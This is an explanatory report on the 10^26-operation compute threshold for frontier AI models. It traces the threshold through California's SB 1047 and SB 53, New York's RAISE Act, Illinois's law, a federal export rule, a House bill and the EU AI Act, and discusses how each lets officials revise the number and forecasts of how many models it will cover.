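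California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, kept 10^26 in his next bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York then rewrote its act to match California's more closely, and a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, calls the California law a model for the Illinois one. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who recommended the 10^26 threshold.

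The 10^26 figure matters more in the state laws than it did in the order. The order's reporting requirement applied to dual-use foundation models, which had to be good at dangerous tasks or easy to adapt to them. The state laws require only that a model be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. Almost any large language model meets that description, so whether one counts as a frontier model depends only on its training compute.

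### SB 1047 and its reset clause

SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than the order did. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

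The bill covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The 10^26 figure would have applied only before 1 January 2027. From that date, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the amount of compute by regulation and revisited it every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation. Biden's order worked similarly, except that it gave Commerce no deadline for replacing the default.

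The cost test would also have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper. At the $30 million that Scharre projected for 10^26 operations in 2029, a developer would reach $100 million only at

(100 ÷ 30) × 10^26 ≈ 3.3 × 10^26 operations.

So the threshold would have more than tripled without any official deciding to change it. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation, which would have pushed the threshold slightly higher.

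Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting to the use of size as the test, so a power to revise the number would not have met his objection. A year later he still signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold and much lighter duties.

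### The export rule of January 2025

BIS never finished its reporting rule, but it issued another regulation that used 10^26. On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls on AI chips and models. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the weights were openly published.

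The rule relied on export-control law, so the revocation did not affect it. BIS could have changed the number by amending the regulation. Instead, the Department of Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses when it releases one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

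According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total counted towards the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model whose first run used 8 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model if its developer used another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. BIS's draft rule had left open whether later training counted. The question matters more now that developers put a growing share of their computing into the later stages.

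A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model should normally fall outside the law, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The Assembly committee that examined the bill said this would keep the law responsive to new technology. Legislators had removed this power by September 2025. A later analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. In both SB 1047 and SB 53, California considered letting an official adjust the law's scope, but it ended up with a system in which officials only give advice.

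California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model. Public comments closed in June 2026. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no filing.

Some summaries wrongly say that the department can change the threshold itself. The National Law Review correctly says that the department can only recommend changes, but infers that the law's scope "will likely evolve over time". Any such change depends on legislators passing a bill and the governor signing it. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, so even if legislators acted promptly on the first recommendation, 10^26 would remain in place for two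 years after SB 53 came into force.

Under the law, the department should also prefer definitions that let developers work out early and easily whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold lets developers do this, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because many companies keep their training compute secret. The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

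### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The amendment replaced most of the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the earlier version identified large developers by compute, while the new one uses California's $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

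The 10^26 threshold for models stayed, and later training counts towards it, as in California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report, which may recommend updates to the act. The office can also make rules to implement the act and ask developers for more information. The provisions granting these two powers don't mention the definition of a frontier model, and a court would probably not let the office use an implementing rule to replace a number in the statute.

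Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. The state's emergency management agency may recommend updates to the act from 2029. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the act, those audits start in 2028.

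A threshold that only legislators can change is legally harder to change, but changing it does not always take longer. New York's amendment was signed 80 days after it was introduced, though the governor and legislators had already agreed on its terms. Commerce, which could act alone, produced only a draft in almost 15 months. Coordination is the harder problem for the states, because if California alone raised its threshold, developers would still have to comply with the old one in New York and Illinois.

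### A federal bill with a one-way adjustment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would bring 10^26 back into federal law. The exponent is garbled in the online text, but PolicyRisk's *HR9925* also gives the figure as 10^26. The main duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

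The bill would let an under secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published.

The bill sets a timetable, which Biden's order lacked, but it lets the official correct only a threshold that is too low. Lowering the threshold would take a new act of Congress, even though the bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower it.

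PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 9925 (119th)*, shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal officials to challenge certain state AI laws in court and to consider withholding funds from states that keep them. The Department of Justice set up a task force to bring these lawsuits in January 2026.

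Trump's order did not repeal any state law, and a President cannot do that by executive order alone. No court is known to have suspended the 10^26 definitions. The order also did not stop states from adopting the number, since New York completed its amendment and Illinois passed its law after Trump signed it.

An act of Congress could override the state laws, because federal law prevails where the two conflict. No such act is known to have passed by December 2026. Some federal proposals would keep much of the states' approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, largely follows the state laws' definition of a frontier model.

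### Two different approaches

The European Union uses a lower number and lets officials change it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities great enough to pose "systemic risk". Its developer then has extra duties to test the model and reduce its risks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

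Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can raise or lower the threshold without a new EU law, so the AI Act is closer to Biden's order in this respect than the American state laws are.

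Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, identifies the models it covers by capability instead of compute. It directs several departments, working through bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations (DLA Piper, 2026). The results determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then work with the government under a voluntary framework.

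Crowell & Moring noted that the order sets no amount of training compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining a covered frontier model. No public version of the definition is known, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions compute.

Direct capability tests avoid the need for a proxy such as compute, but they are hard to run before a model exists. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the classified process. Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered, but unlike with the 10^26 threshold, they cannot work it out from a published rule.

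### What happens if the number stays the same

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers use more compute. In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148.

Epoch AI's later projection, whose figures Crowell & Moring still gave in July 2026, is somewhat higher. If the number grows by the same percentage each year from Epoch's 30 models at the start of 2027 to 200 at the start of 2030, the total at the end of 2028 would be

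30 × (200 ÷ 30)^(2/3) ≈ 106 models.

This is within Kumar and Manning's range. Published counts of actual models are still far lower. Companies' secrecy explains part of the gap, but the forecasts may also prove too high.

The number of regulated companies would grow more slowly than the number of models above 10^26, because one large company may release several frontier models a year. The heaviest state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers that cross 10^26 as computing gets cheaper would mostly have to publish short reports and disclose serious incidents. The revenue test therefore limits the burden of keeping the threshold at 10^26.

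It does nothing about capable models that stay below the threshold. The Reason Foundation, which raises this objection to SB 53, puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months, or three doublings in four years. After four years a developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

Scharre estimates a hundredfold gain over four years, which would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. Legislators who wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to choose between very different numbers.

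Kumar and Manning also examined a self-adjusting threshold like the one Heim and Koessler mention, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a rule would keep that number fairly steady without repeated votes, but none of the three states has adopted one.
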